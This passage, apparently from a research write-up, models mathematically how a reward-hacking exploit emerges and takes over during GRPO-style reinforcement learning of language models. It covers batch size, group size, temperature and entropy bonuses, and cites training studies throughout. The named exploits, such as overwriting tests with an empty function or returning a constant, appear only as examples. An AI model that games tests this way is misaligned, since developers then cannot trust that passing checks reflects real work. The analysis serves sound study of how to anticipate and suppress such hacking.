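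With a group-mean baseline, the exploit's probability stops falling once all honest rollouts earn the same reward, because their advantages are then zero. The table shows how much the timing matters, assuming nothing else changes the exploit's share.

| Length of the decline | Exploit share afterwards | Mean further wait for an exploit | Runs with no exploit by step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.008% | 48 steps | 1% |
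| 10 steps | 0.0007% | 580 steps | 38% |
| 20 steps | 0.000005% | 86,000 steps | 52% |
| Endless | approaches zero | infinite | 52% |

In the first three rows, the exploit is certain to appear eventually. When every sampled rollout is honest and earns the same reward, the policy does not change, so the committal rate is 0. With the baseline, the exploit is delayed rather than permanently excluded, but after 20 steps of decline, the delay is far longer than any normal training run.

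In real training, updates don't stop completely, because harder prompts still produce mixed rewards, and updates on those prompts can also change the exploit's probability on easy prompts.

Training several times makes it more likely that at least one run discovers the exploit. With the endless decline, the chance that at least one of five independent runs samples it is 96%. Mei, Dai and colleagues recommend running a fast algorithm several times and keeping the run with the highest reward, since the number of runs needed grows only logarithmically as the acceptable failure rate shrinks. But if the exploit earns the highest reward, this choice favours a run that found it.

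The same mechanism can preserve an exploit after it stops being rewarded. Suppose 99.9% of rollouts are exploits when the developers repair the checker. Exploits now receive a reward of 0, while honest attempts receive 1 with a probability of 20% and 0 otherwise. A group that contains only exploits and failed attempts has equal rewards and produces no update, so the policy can learn only when a group contains a successful honest attempt. With batches of 256 rollouts, that would happen about once every 20 steps, so the exploit would remain dominant for some time in the bandit model.

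### Ties between equally rewarded behaviours

In the LeetCode task with overwritable tests, a correct solution and a successful exploit both receive a reward of 3.5, so neither has a lasting reward advantage on a problem that the model can learn to solve reliably. The replicator law predicts that the ratio of two equally rewarded arms stays the same on average. Under ordinary softmax gradient ascent, the ratio shifts toward the more common arm.

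Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, show that each average update multiplies the ratio of the two arms' probabilities, π1/π2, by

exp[η (π1 − π2)(r − R̄)],

where r is their shared reward and R̄ is the policy's average reward. As long as some rollouts still fail, R̄ is below r and the gap between the two arms widens. Even if they start out exactly equal, a finite batch will usually contain more of one than of the other, and this small difference then grows.

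In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) tested this on a softmax policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps without a KL penalty, with five runs from each of three starting distributions.

| Starting ratio of the three correct outputs | Dominant output after training |
|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | the first in three runs, the second in one, the third in one |
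| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | the initial leader in all five |
| 4 : 2 : 1 | the initial leader in all five |

A modest lead decided the winner every time, and without one the winner was arbitrary. The total probability of a correct output stayed high throughout, so the reward curve would not have shown the alternatives disappearing.

Lochab and colleagues call the collapse irreversible once an output's probability is far below 1/G, where G is the number of rollouts in a group. This is nearly true for a run of ordinary length, but it is too strong mathematically, because the policy eventually samples such an output. Rare outputs also stop losing probability once every sampled output is correct, because the advantages are then zero.

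Language models also concentrate on fewer solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on five kinds of problem with three reinforcement-learning objectives. They measured diversity as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions, and it fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, it solved as few as 22 in more than one way.

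These results support the claim that training concentrates on one solution, but not the claim that the choice of solution is arbitrary, since they don't show whether repeated runs settle on different solutions. The study does report that combining answers from two independent models covers more solutions than either model alone, because the models collapse onto different answers. But the models may have preferred different answers before this training.

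Both papers propose remedies. Lochab and colleagues give rare correct answers more weight when they appear among the rollouts. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that, averaged across the five kinds of problem, this improved diversity less than repeatedly training on stored examples. Reweighting depends on what was sampled, because it can't help a solution that none of the current rollouts contain.

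When an exploit and a correct solution earn the same reward, training usually favours whichever is more common on that prompt at the start. This helps correct solutions on problems that the model solves more often than it hacks, but even a rare exploit may be the more common of the two on problems that the model almost never solves.

Two exploits may also earn the same reward, such as replacing the tests with an empty function and replacing them with print statements. Two runs with identical settings could then settle on different exploits, and a detector built from examples from one run might miss the exploit in the other.

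### What the convergence theorems leave out

Mei, Zhong and colleagues proved that softmax gradient ascent from sampled rewards converges to the best arm with probability 1, even with noisy rewards and a constant learning rate. If the exploit has the highest average reward, it is therefore guaranteed to take over eventually. The proof requires a small learning rate, though. For three arms (failure, honest work and the exploit) with average rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and individual rewards no larger than 1, the required rate is about 0.0002.

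*Small steps no more* (2025) removed this restriction and proved convergence for any constant learning rate. A central step in the proof shows that the policy can't keep drawing a single arm forever. If it did, the other arms' logits would change by only a finite total. The favoured arm's logit would also rise by only a finite total, because each increase is proportional to the shrinking probability of the other arms. All probabilities would then stay above some positive minimum, so the policy would draw the other arms again, which contradicts the assumption.

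The theorem assumes no two arms have the same average reward. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to arms that share parameters through a linear model, under certain conditions on the arms' features. This is a step towards language models, where behaviours share parameters in a much more complicated way.

The theorems give little information about how long convergence takes. Mei, Zhong and colleagues prove that in some problems, the policy performs only about as well as the second-best arm for a time proportional to 1/q0, where q0 is the best arm's starting probability. In their simulations with ten arms, the best arm started with a probability of 2% or 3% and became dominant only after a long plateau.

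Subtracting the average reward so far slowed progress in those simulations, which surprised the researchers. They explain that the average is close to the dominant arm's reward, so drawing the best arm raises its logit only a little. In the example with honest work at 0.8, an exploit rollout would count as +0.2 instead of +1. This explanation is incomplete, because without the baseline, draws of the other arms also lower the exploit's logit, and the average update is the same with or without the baseline. The difference must come from the randomness of individual updates, so it may be smaller with large batches.

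Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, gives a guarantee for a finite run of n draws. It limits the regret, meaning the total reward lost compared with always drawing the best arm. With k arms, the learning rate must satisfy

η ≤ Δmin² / (120 Δmax ln(nk)),

where Δmin and Δmax are the smallest and largest gaps between the best arm's reward and that of an inferior arm. The regret is then at most a constant times k ln(n) ln(k)/η.

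A run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts each has n = 51,200. If each rollout counts as a separate update and the rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1, the learning rate can be at most 0.000028. If the unspecified constant is 1, the bound on regret is about 1.3 million. But the run's regret can't exceed 51,200 even if every rollout fails, so the bound is uninformative. The theorem also assumes that all arms start equally likely, which is far more favourable to the exploit than a starting probability of 0.1%.

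Larger learning rates can leave the policy stuck for a long time. Lattimore cites his earlier result for a continuous-time version of the algorithm, with rewards of 1 for the best arm, 1 − Δmin for the second-best and 0 for the others. If the learning rate is a large enough multiple of Δmin², regret grows in proportion to the length of the run, even when the run is long. With Δmin = 0.2, these are the rewards of an exploit (1), honest work (0.8) and several kinds of failure (0). Regret would grow in this way if the policy stayed on honest work.

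This doesn't contradict *Small steps no more*, which describes the limit of an endless run. The speed of convergence is also less certain than convergence itself. Lattimore reports that in 2025 Baudry and colleagues found a gap in the regret proof of *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, and correcting it probably gives a somewhat weaker rate. So for a run of a few hundred steps, the theorems don't rule out that an exploit with the highest reward never appears, or that one with a lower reward stays dominant until training ends.

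## Batch size and learning rate

In the stepwise model, each sampled exploit adds a fixed amount J to the exploit's log-odds. J depends on the learning rate η and the batch size N, and it determines how long the takeover takes and how much that time varies between runs. η and N also determine how closely a single update follows the average update that the growth laws describe.

### Push and noise in one step

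Under ordinary gradient ascent with the batch mean as baseline, a batch with K exploits among its N rollouts changes the log-odds by ηΔ(K/N)(1 − K/N). While the exploit is rare, this is about ηΔK/N, so each sampled exploit contributes

J = ηΔ/N.

K has a mean of Nq and a standard deviation of about √(Nq). The expected push on the log-odds is therefore ηΔq, with a standard deviation of ηΔ√(q/N). Dividing one by the other gives the signal-to-noise ratio of a single step:

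√(Nq).

With 256 rollouts, the ratio of the push to the noise is 0.5 when the exploit's share is 0.1%, 1.6 at 1% and 5 at 10%. Quadrupling the batch doubles the ratio. The learning rate doesn't affect it because it scales the push and the noise equally.

The ratio can be below 1 even when updates rarely lower the exploit's log-odds. When the exploit's share is 0.1%, 77% of batches contain no exploit and leave the log-odds unchanged, while a batch with one exploit raises them by 3.9 times the average update. In the two-armed bandit, sampling noise therefore changes the timing of the exploit's growth but not its direction.

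The reward gap cancels too, but only if every sampled exploit has the same advantage. The group mean varies by chance, and so does the exploit's small advantage over it. If honest attempts succeed 90% of the time and groups contain 16 rollouts, this variation lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by about a fifth.

The same calculation gives the exploit's *noise scale*, which *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the variance of the gradient from a single rollout divided by the squared length of the average gradient. A batch has to be much larger than the noise scale for one update to be close to the average. For a rare exploit, the variance is Δ²q and the squared mean is Δ²q², so the noise scale is 1/q, or 1,000 rollouts when the exploit's share q is 0.1%.

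Longer tasks are noisier because one final reward reinforces or discourages every action in the rollout. Wei and colleagues measured this in simulated control tasks. For GRPO on a running robot, the noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 rollouts as episodes lengthened from 5 to 200 actions. For a pendulum, it rose from 13 to 533. The bandit model treats a whole rollout as one action, so it leaves out this source of noise. When a long rollout contains an exploit, the reward also reinforces everything else the model did in that rollout, so the exploit may be harder to learn than an equally rare one in a short answer.

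Language models can have much higher noise scales. In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small mathematics model with GRPO and found a noise scale above 60,000 answers at nearly every checkpoint they examined. This figure adds up noise in all directions of the parameter space, whereas 1/q counts only noise in the exploit's log-odds, so the two can't be compared directly.

### Why the rule in genetics is different

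In a population of N individuals, a rare variant with frequency p and advantage s increases in frequency by sp per generation on average, with a standard deviation of about √(p/N). The ratio of the average increase to the standard deviation is s√(Np), which can be below 1 even for a variant that is almost certain to win. For example, the ratio is only 0.7 for a variant with s = 0.1 and 50 copies (Np = 50), which is practically safe from extinction.

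Geneticists therefore compare selection and drift over the time selection takes to change a common variant's frequency substantially, which is on the order of 1/s generations. Drift changes the frequency by roughly √(1/(Ns)) over that time, so selection dominates if Ns is well above 1.

The corresponding calculation for training takes a stretch over which the log-odds should rise by some fixed distance D. This takes D/(ηΔq) steps, and each step adds a variance of η²Δ²q/N. The accumulated variance is

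DηΔ/N = DJ.

Training is repeatable if N/(ηΔ) is well above 1. This condition does not depend on the exploit's share. When the exploit is rarer, each step is noisier relative to its expected size, but the exploit also needs more steps, so the noise averages out to the same extent.

The strength of selection is in the numerator of the genetic condition, while the learning rate is in the denominator of the training condition. A population drifts even without selection, so stronger selection makes the outcome more predictable. In the bandit, the policy changes only through updates, so the learning rate scales both the random and the systematic parts of each change. With a higher learning rate, the policy moves the same distance in fewer steps, so the noise averages out less.

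Geodesic illustrated this with two arms that earned the same reward and started with equal probabilities. Runs with large groups and a low learning rate ended with more similar policies than runs with small groups and a high learning rate. The two sets of runs also differed in length, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the settings.

### Delay in steps and in rollouts

Substituting J = ηΔ/N into the stepwise model gives an expected takeover time of

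1 / (Nq0(1 − e^(−ηΔ/N))) steps.

If J is small, the delay is about 1/(ηΔq0), which depends on the learning rate and hardly at all on the batch size. If J is large, the delay is about 1/(Nq0), the mean wait for the first exploit, so the batch size determines it and the learning rate has little influence. The table starts from N = 256, q0 = 0.001% and J = 0.1, and changes the batch size, the learning rate or both.

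| Change | J | Steps to takeover | Rollouts to takeover | Coefficient of variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 4,100 | 1.05 million | 22% |
| Learning rate × 4 | 0.4 | 1,180 | 0.30 million | 44% |
| Batch size × 4 | 0.025 | 3,950 | 4.05 million | 11% |
| Both × 4 | 0.1 | 1,030 | 1.05 million | 22% |

The larger batch brings the first exploit forward from step 391 to step 98 on average, but barely changes when takeover happens, because each exploit then has a quarter of the effect. The number of rollouts before takeover depends only on J and q0. If a developer quadruples the batch without changing the learning rate, takeover therefore takes about four times as many rollouts, and repeated runs vary less.

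Under the growth laws, the takeover width is inversely proportional to the learning rate and doesn't depend on N. When J is small, the delay shortens in the same proportion, so a higher learning rate speeds up the takeover without making it more abrupt relative to the delay. When J is large, a higher learning rate shortens the takeover but not the wait for the first exploit, so the onset becomes more abrupt relative to that wait.

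The width of the takeover also limits how large J can be. Under the softmax law, a takeover that lasts 20 steps implies ηΔ = 1.33. With 256 rollouts, J is only 0.005, and the coefficient of variation of the onset between identical runs is about 5%. If a takeover is gradual but its onset varies much more than that, the fixed-J model is missing a source of variation, such as larger jumps early in training.

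The Adam optimizer could produce larger early jumps, because it divides each parameter's update by the typical size of that parameter's gradient. If a parameter's gradient was zero until the first exploit appeared, a single isolated gradient eventually moves it by about 32η under Adam's usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999. This holds however small the gradient is, so a larger batch shrinks the gradient without reducing the movement. This is an extreme case, because few parameters in a language model are likely to be so specific to one behaviour.

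### Learning rates that scale with the batch

If noise dominates the gradient, the gradient's typical size falls like 1/√N. Adam divides by this size, which enlarges the update in proportion to √N, so the effect of one exploit is proportional to η/√N rather than η/N. Keeping J constant therefore requires raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so a fourfold larger batch needs twice the learning rate.

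Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this rule with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They used groups of eight answers and varied the number of prompts per batch. With square-root scaling, runs with 64 to 1,024 prompts followed almost the same learning curve when plotted against the number of answers used, but runs with 2,048 and 4,096 prompts did not.

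They also doubled the batch from 128 to 256 prompts at a fixed learning rate. Plain gradient ascent would then need as many steps as before, while Adam in the noise-dominated regime would need 71% as many. The measured figure was between 75% and 83%, closer to the prediction for Adam.

These experiments concern the *critical batch size*, above which additional rollouts per step bring diminishing returns. Li, Wang and colleagues define it as the smallest batch that makes at least half as much progress per step as the best batch size. In a widely used empirical formula, the number of steps to a target is

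minimum steps × (1 + critical batch size / batch size).

A batch at the critical size thus needs twice the minimum number of steps. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of a plateau at large batch sizes. The share of harmful content detected at 90% precision was 0.18 with a batch of 128, 0.81 with 1,024, and 0.85 with both 2,048 and 4,096.

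The critical batch size also depends on the learning rate. Li, Quan and colleagues applied square-root scaling to batches of 512 to 8,192 answers, with eight optimizer steps per batch. The critical size fell from about 9,000 answers to 2,000 as they raised the base learning rate tenfold. They attribute this to the curvature of the loss. Training with larger batches takes fewer but longer steps, and some of the movement in a long step is wasted when the loss is curved.

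In the bandit model, an exploit can have a much larger critical batch size than the task. The exploit's noise scale is 1/q, where q is its share of rollouts, so at a share of 0.001%, returns from larger batches would diminish only at around 100,000 rollouts. Doubling a batch of 4,096 may barely speed up honest learning, but it would still halve the average number of steps before the first exploit appears.

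Li, Quan and colleagues also found that training collapsed when they removed GRPO's clipping rule, and that the timing depended on the number of answers rather than the number of steps. At matched learning rates, runs with a batch of 4,096 collapsed after 56 to 80 optimizer steps, and a run with a batch of 512 collapsed after 648, but all of these runs had used between about 29,000 and 41,000 answers. They attribute the collapse to the policy drifting a certain distance, and say that square-root scaling keeps the drift per answer constant.

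The bandit model predicts the same pattern for an exploit, since the takeover time, measured in rollouts, depends only on J and q0. The collapse experiment supports this only indirectly, because it involved no exploit and a collapse doesn't require the model to discover a rare behaviour. The timing of collapse also varied between repeated runs, so the evidence comes mainly from the trend across 21 runs without clipping. A direct test would compare exploit onset at several batch sizes, with the learning rate scaled to match.

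### Group size and the number of prompts

A batch of 256 rollouts can consist of 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each or 4 prompts with 64 each. In GRPO, this choice affects a rare exploit even though the total is the same. Suppose no honest attempt earns a reward. A group with K exploits then pushes the log-odds by η times

√((K/G)(1 − K/G)).

The smooth GRPO law replaces K/G by its average, q, and gets a push of about √q. But when Gq is far below 1, almost every group has no exploits and contributes nothing. A group has exactly one exploit with a probability of about Gq, and its push is √(G − 1)/G. The average over all groups is therefore about

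q√(G − 1).

At q = 0.1% and G = 16, this is 0.0039, while the smooth law gives 0.032, about eight times as much. The onset times below come from averaging the push over all values of K and numerically integrating the resulting growth equation.

| Group size | Average push at q = 0.1% | t50 from 0.1% | Takeover width | Width as a share of t50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0039 | 268 | 11.4 | 4% |
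| 64 | 0.0078 | 142 | 10.8 | 8% |
| Infinite (smooth GRPO law) | 0.032 | 63 | 10.7 | 17% |

The push is in units of η and times are in units of 1/η. Increasing the group size from 16 to 64 rollouts doubles the early push and nearly halves the delay, but hardly changes the takeover width. By the takeover, almost every group contains some exploits, so the smooth law is accurate.

With practical group sizes, a rare exploit therefore grows much as it would under the softmax law, with its share rising at a rate proportional to q². Growth departs from this pattern only as the share approaches 1/G, about 6% for groups of 16, so the onset is more abrupt than the smooth GRPO law predicts. For a run that starts with 0.09% exploits and reaches 50% at step 90, the predicted takeover width falls from 14 steps to between 3 and 4.

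At a fixed batch size N, larger groups also increase J, because a lone exploit in a group of G adds η√(G − 1)/N to the log-odds. For a rare exploit, changing from 16 groups of 16 to 4 groups of 64 has about the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Either change shortens the wait and increases the variation between runs, but leaves the ratio √(Nq) the same.

This dependence on group size comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Without the division, the expected push is ηΔq(1 − q)(1 − 1/G), which rises by only 5% between G = 16 and G = 64. The dependence also weakens on prompts where honest attempts often succeed, because most groups then contain both successes and failures even without an exploit.

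Li, Wang and colleagues found that the model learned similarly with groups of 8 and 16 when the total number of answers per batch was the same. This is compatible with the calculation, because they had removed problems that the model always or never solved and favoured those with a success rate near 50%. At a rate of 50%, the average push differs by only about 4% between the two group sizes. For a rare exploit on a problem the model can't solve, the push would be 46% greater with groups of 16.

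Using fewer prompts per batch has a disadvantage when the exploit works on only a small share of prompts. In the earlier example, the exploit was possible on 1% of prompts and appeared in 10% of the rollouts for each of those prompts. With 16 prompts of 16 rollouts, 12% of batches contained an exploit. With 4 prompts of 64 rollouts, only 4% would, because fewer batches include a prompt where the exploit is possible. Discovering such an exploit depends more on the number of prompts than on the total number of rollouts.

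*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) recommends that, for a fixed total batch, developers with more computing power use larger groups (more rollouts per problem) and fewer problems. It adds that, on hard problems, the number of problems per batch must stay above a minimum. If honest attempts at these problems nearly always fail, the larger groups would also strengthen the push towards a rare exploit.

### What happens to rare correct answers

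Most of the evidence on group size and rare behaviour concerns unusual correct solutions. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group leads to an update but contains no example of a particular rare solution. If μ is the total probability of a correct answer and τ the part that belongs to the rare solution, the probability of such a miss is

(1 − τ)^G − (μ − τ)^G − (1 − μ)^G.

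The first term is the chance that the group contains no rare solution. The other two remove groups in which all answers are correct or all are wrong, since these produce no update. Very small groups often have equal rewards and so produce no update, while very large groups usually include the rare solution. Groups of intermediate size are the most likely to reinforce common solutions without sampling the rare one.

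Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with five group sizes. The table compares their results with the formula for an illustrative case in which half of all answers are correct and 1% use the rare solution. Pass@1 is the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, and pass@256 is the percentage solved at least once in 256 attempts. The last column shows the rise in negative log-likelihood for correct answers that were rare before training, so higher values mean these answers lost more probability.

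| Group size | Calculated chance of a miss | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Loss on rare correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 84% | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 92% | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 85% | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 72% | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |

The measured loss and the calculated chance of a miss both peak at groups of eight. This exact agreement depends on the values chosen for μ and τ, which vary between problems and change during training. The experiment therefore supports a loss that rises and then falls as groups get larger, but not a general rule that eight is the worst group size. Before training, pass@256 was 70.5, so training with groups of eight reduced the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts.

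In a control run with groups of eight, a lower learning rate also raised pass@256 on mathematics, from 64.1 to 69.2, without reducing pass@1. On tasks unlike the training problems, the gain was smaller, from 55.9 to 57.9. The mathematics result fits the idea that smaller updates let chance differences between groups average out, but a lower learning rate also means less training in the same number of steps.

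In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) studied which correct answers GRPO reinforces. They trained a theorem-proving model with 32 attempts per theorem and a checker that accepts only valid proofs. For the first 800 theorems, they ranked the sampled proofs by initial probability and checked which had become more likely by the end of training. Training usually raised the probability of the common proofs, but almost never raised that of the rarest.

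Two remedies were tested in training a theorem prover with GRPO. The first reduces a correct proof's reward by up to about a quarter if the proof is among the more probable answers in its group. The second takes several optimizer steps on each batch. The early steps push common proofs up to the clipping limit, so the later steps act mainly on rarer ones. During one pass through 9,600 theorems, the original model solved 7,707, standard GRPO 7,860, and a run with both remedies 8,065. That run also had a stronger KL penalty, so the remedies may not account for the whole difference.

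#### Whether the results carry over to exploits

These findings apply most directly to an exploit on problems that the model often solves honestly. If overwriting the tests and solving the problem earn the same reward, the rare exploit is in the same position as a rare correct proof. Training on groups that contain honest successes but no exploit reinforces the honest solutions and lowers the exploit's probability. An intermediate group size could then help suppress it.

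If the model never solves a problem honestly, only the exploit earns a reward, so μ = τ and the miss formula gives exactly zero. Every update on that problem comes from a group containing an exploit. In this case, larger groups strengthen the exploit, as in the calculation with √(G − 1), and no intermediate group size protects against it.

An unusual proof usually solves one theorem, so its survival depends on the G attempts at that theorem, but an exploit such as overwriting the tests can work on many problems. If the model transfers what it learns between problems, an exploit missed on one can still gain probability from another, so its survival depends on the whole batch of N rollouts.

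Remedies that protect rare correct answers could therefore also help a rare exploit. Under the reward used by He and colleagues, an exploit that ties with a common honest solution would gain an advantage of up to about a quarter of the reward. F-GRPO multiplies a group's advantages by a power of the group's failure rate. With its most often selected setting, a group of eight with one success keeps 94% of its weight, while a group with seven successes keeps 35%. The first exploit on an otherwise unsolved problem would keep nearly its full effect, while updates from problems the model already solves well would shrink much more.

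## Sampling temperature and entropy bonuses

Two settings control how widely a policy explores. The software divides the logits by the *temperature* T before sampling each token, so unlikely tokens appear more often when T is above 1 and less often when it is below 1. An *entropy bonus* changes the objective by rewarding the policy for spreading probability over many options, which moves the point where training settles. Temperature alone doesn't move that point, because the arm with the highest reward stays the same and training can offset a higher T with larger logits.

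### A rare exploit at different temperatures

A softmax over two options depends only on the logit gap divided by T, as in Gao and Pavel (2017), *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*. Changing the temperature from 1 to T therefore divides the log-odds by T. An exploit that depends on a single decision with a probability of 0.1% has log-odds of −6.91. At T = 1.3 the log-odds become −5.31, a probability of 0.49%, and at T = 0.7 they become −9.87, a probability of 0.005%. With 256 rollouts per batch, the mean wait for the first exploit is about 4 steps at T = 1, 1.4 steps at T = 1.3, and 76 steps at T = 0.7. A developer who measures q0 at one temperature and trains at another can badly misjudge the wait.

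Temperature has a larger effect when an exploit needs several unlikely tokens. If an exploit depends on three two-way choices, each with a 1% chance of going its way at T = 1, its probability is one in a million. At T = 1.3 each chance rises to 2.8%, and the exploit becomes 23 times more likely. At T = 0.7 it becomes about 360 times less likely. In general, when a sequence consists of rare two-way choices like these, temperature changes its probability from q to roughly q^(1/T).

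A higher temperature raises an unlikely token's probability less in a real vocabulary than in one with only a few tokens, because many other unlikely tokens gain too. Suppose one token has a probability of 50% and 500 others have 0.1% each. At T = 1.3, each of the 500 rises only to 0.16%, while the leading token falls to 19%.

Many training setups also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to a total probability p. With p = 0.95, in a choice between two tokens, one with probability 0.1% is never sampled. Deng and colleagues trained with T = 0.7 and top-p 0.95, so the exploits in their runs must have been reachable through tokens that survived this cut. An exploit that requires a discarded token is absent, like a mutation that no individual carries, until training on other rollouts raises that token's probability enough for top-p to keep it.

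Higher temperature can also make an exploit fail after it has started. Suppose the rare opening must be followed by several exact tokens, each with a 99.9% chance of being right. At T = 1.3, the chance of an error rises from 0.1% to 0.49% per token.

| Exploit | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare opening only | 0.0052% | 0.10% | 0.49% |
| Opening and 200 exact tokens | 0.0051% | 0.082% | 0.18% |
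| Opening and 1,000 exact tokens | 0.0049% | 0.037% | 0.0036% |

Raising T from 1 to 1.3 makes the complete exploit more common if it requires fewer than about 400 exact tokens, and rarer if it requires more. Returning a constant or defining an empty test function takes a few dozen tokens, so these exploits become more common. A long script that has to manipulate the checker precisely might not.

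### Rollouts at one temperature, gradients at another

If the software also divides the logits by T when it computes gradients, training follows the gradient of the reward that the sampled policy earns. Let μ be the exploit's share among rollouts drawn at temperature T. The softmax law becomes

dz/dt = (ηΔ/T) μ(1 − μ).

The log-odds of the sampled policy are z/T, which brings in a second factor of 1/T. Both t50 and the takeover width are therefore T² times what the softmax law gives for a starting share of μ0. For an exploit with a share of 0.1% at T = 1, in units of 1/(ηΔ), this gives:

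| Temperature | Starting share in rollouts | t50 | Takeover width | Width as a share of t50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.005% | 9,460 | 13 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,013 | 27 | 3% |
| 1.3 | 0.49% | 361 | 45 | 12% |

A higher temperature makes the onset earlier and less abrupt.

Some software draws rollouts at temperature T but computes gradients as if T were 1. This hardly matters in the bandit, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. The probabilities in the gradient therefore cancel, and the update differs from the correct one only by a factor of T.

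The cancellation fails inside a longer answer. Consider one point in the text, and let Ā be the average advantage of the rollouts that pass through it. If the software samples a token with probability μ but uses π in the gradient, the token's logit changes on average in proportion to

μ(A − Ā) + Ā(μ − π),

where A is the average advantage of rollouts that choose this token. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, and the second exists only because of the mismatch. Suppose the choice makes no difference to the reward, so the first term is zero, and rollouts through this point do well, so Ā is positive. If T = 0.7, a token with π = 0.1% has μ = 0.005%, and the second term keeps pushing it down. The model learns to imitate its own low-temperature output. At T = 1.3 the token drifts upwards instead, and both directions reverse where Ā is negative.

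Weighting each rollout by the ratio of its probability at T = 1 to its probability at the sampling temperature removes this drift, but it also removes much of temperature's effect on the delay. At T = 1.3, the single-decision exploit appears 4.9 times as often and each appearance counts about a fifth as much, so the expected update is the same as at T = 1. In the stepwise model, the jumps become smaller and more frequent. The first exploit appears sooner, but the takeover happens at about the same time if the jumps were already small. At T = 0.7, the exploit is 19 times rarer and each appearance counts 19 times as much, so repeated runs vary more.

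### The selection-mutation equation

Temperature and entropy are easy to confuse partly because one classic learning rule, Boltzmann Q-learning, controls both with the same number, T. The learner keeps an estimate Q_i of each arm's reward and chooses arms by a softmax of Q_i/T. *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems* (Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts, 2003) connected this rule to evolutionary dynamics, and *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) gives a short derivation.

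Each update moves an estimate towards the observed reward r_i at a learning rate α. In continuous time,

dQ_i/dt = α(r_i − Q_i).

Let x_i be the probability of arm i. Its logarithm is Q_i/T minus a term common to all arms, so

(1/x_i) dx_i/dt = (α/T) [(r_i − R̄) − (Q_i − Q̄)],

where R̄ and Q̄ are averages weighted by the current probabilities. The softmax also fixes the differences between estimates, Q_i − Q_k = T ln(x_i/x_k). Averaging this over k replaces Q_i − Q̄ by T(ln x_i + H), where H = −Σ x_k ln x_k is the entropy of the policy. The result is

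dx_i/dt = (α/T) x_i (r_i − R̄) − α x_i (ln x_i + H).

The first term is the replicator equation. The second term raises any arm's probability that is below e^(−H) and lowers any above it. If the policy is uniform, every arm's probability equals e^(−H), so the second term is zero.

With two arms, the equation reduces to dz/dt = (α/T)(Δ − Tz). The log-odds stop changing at z = Δ/T, so an exploit with Δ = 0.2 settles at a probability of 88% when T = 0.1. With more arms, the final probabilities are proportional to e^(r_i/T). These probabilities maximise expected reward plus T times the entropy, so temperature acts as an entropy bonus in this rule. The Q-values stop changing when they reach the true rewards, but the logits in policy-gradient training have no such stopping point, so temperature affects only the sampling there.

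The derivation also assumes that every arm's estimate is updated equally often. Kianercy and Galstyan point out that a learner which updates only the arms it plays will update rare ones rarely, unless it scales up those updates to compensate. Language-model training doesn't normally do this, so it is closer to the softmax law. An entropy bonus with weight τ then gives

dz/dt = η q(1 − q)(Δ − τz).

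For a rare exploit, z is negative and the bonus works like extra reward of τ|z|. At a share of 0.1% and τ = 0.01, this is 0.07. That adds little when the exploit competes with failure and Δ is 1, but it adds about a third when the exploit competes with honest work and Δ is 0.2. In the two-armed bandit, no value of τ keeps a higher-reward exploit's share below one half, because Δ/τ is always positive.

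### How far the entropy term resembles mutation

Tuyls and colleagues call the entropy term mutation, and *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) also treats it this way, with temperature as the level of mutation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the balance as selection against diffusion. But *Continuous Strategy Replicator Dynamics for Multi-Agent Learning* (2009) says the term has no direct analogue in population biology, and the mathematics mostly supports that view.

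Mutation keeps harmful variants in a population by creating them as fast as selection removes them. If mutation produces a variant with disadvantage s at rate u per generation, the variant's frequency settles near u/s, the *mutation-selection balance*. With u = 0.001% and s = 0.1, the frequency is 0.01%, and doubling s halves it. An entropy bonus with coefficient τ also preserves inferior behaviours, but their final share is roughly e^(−s/τ). With τ = 0.01 and s = 0.1, the share is 0.005%, and doubling s cuts it to two in a billion.

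Another biological result is the *error threshold*. Suppose the fittest genome reproduces σ times as fast as the rest, has L sites, and copies each site wrongly with probability u. It persists only if σ(1 − u)^L is above 1. With σ = 2 and u = 0.1%, a genome longer than about 690 sites doesn't meet this condition, and mutation spreads the population over less fit variants.

The long exploit at high temperature has the same arithmetic, with slips in place of copying errors. But a reinforced exploit's tokens become more certain, so training reduces its slip rate, whereas in the biological model u is fixed. An entropy bonus prevents the slip rate from falling to zero and can produce a real threshold. If one exact answer earns Δ more than M worthless ones, its final share is

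e^(Δ/τ) / (e^(Δ/τ) + M),

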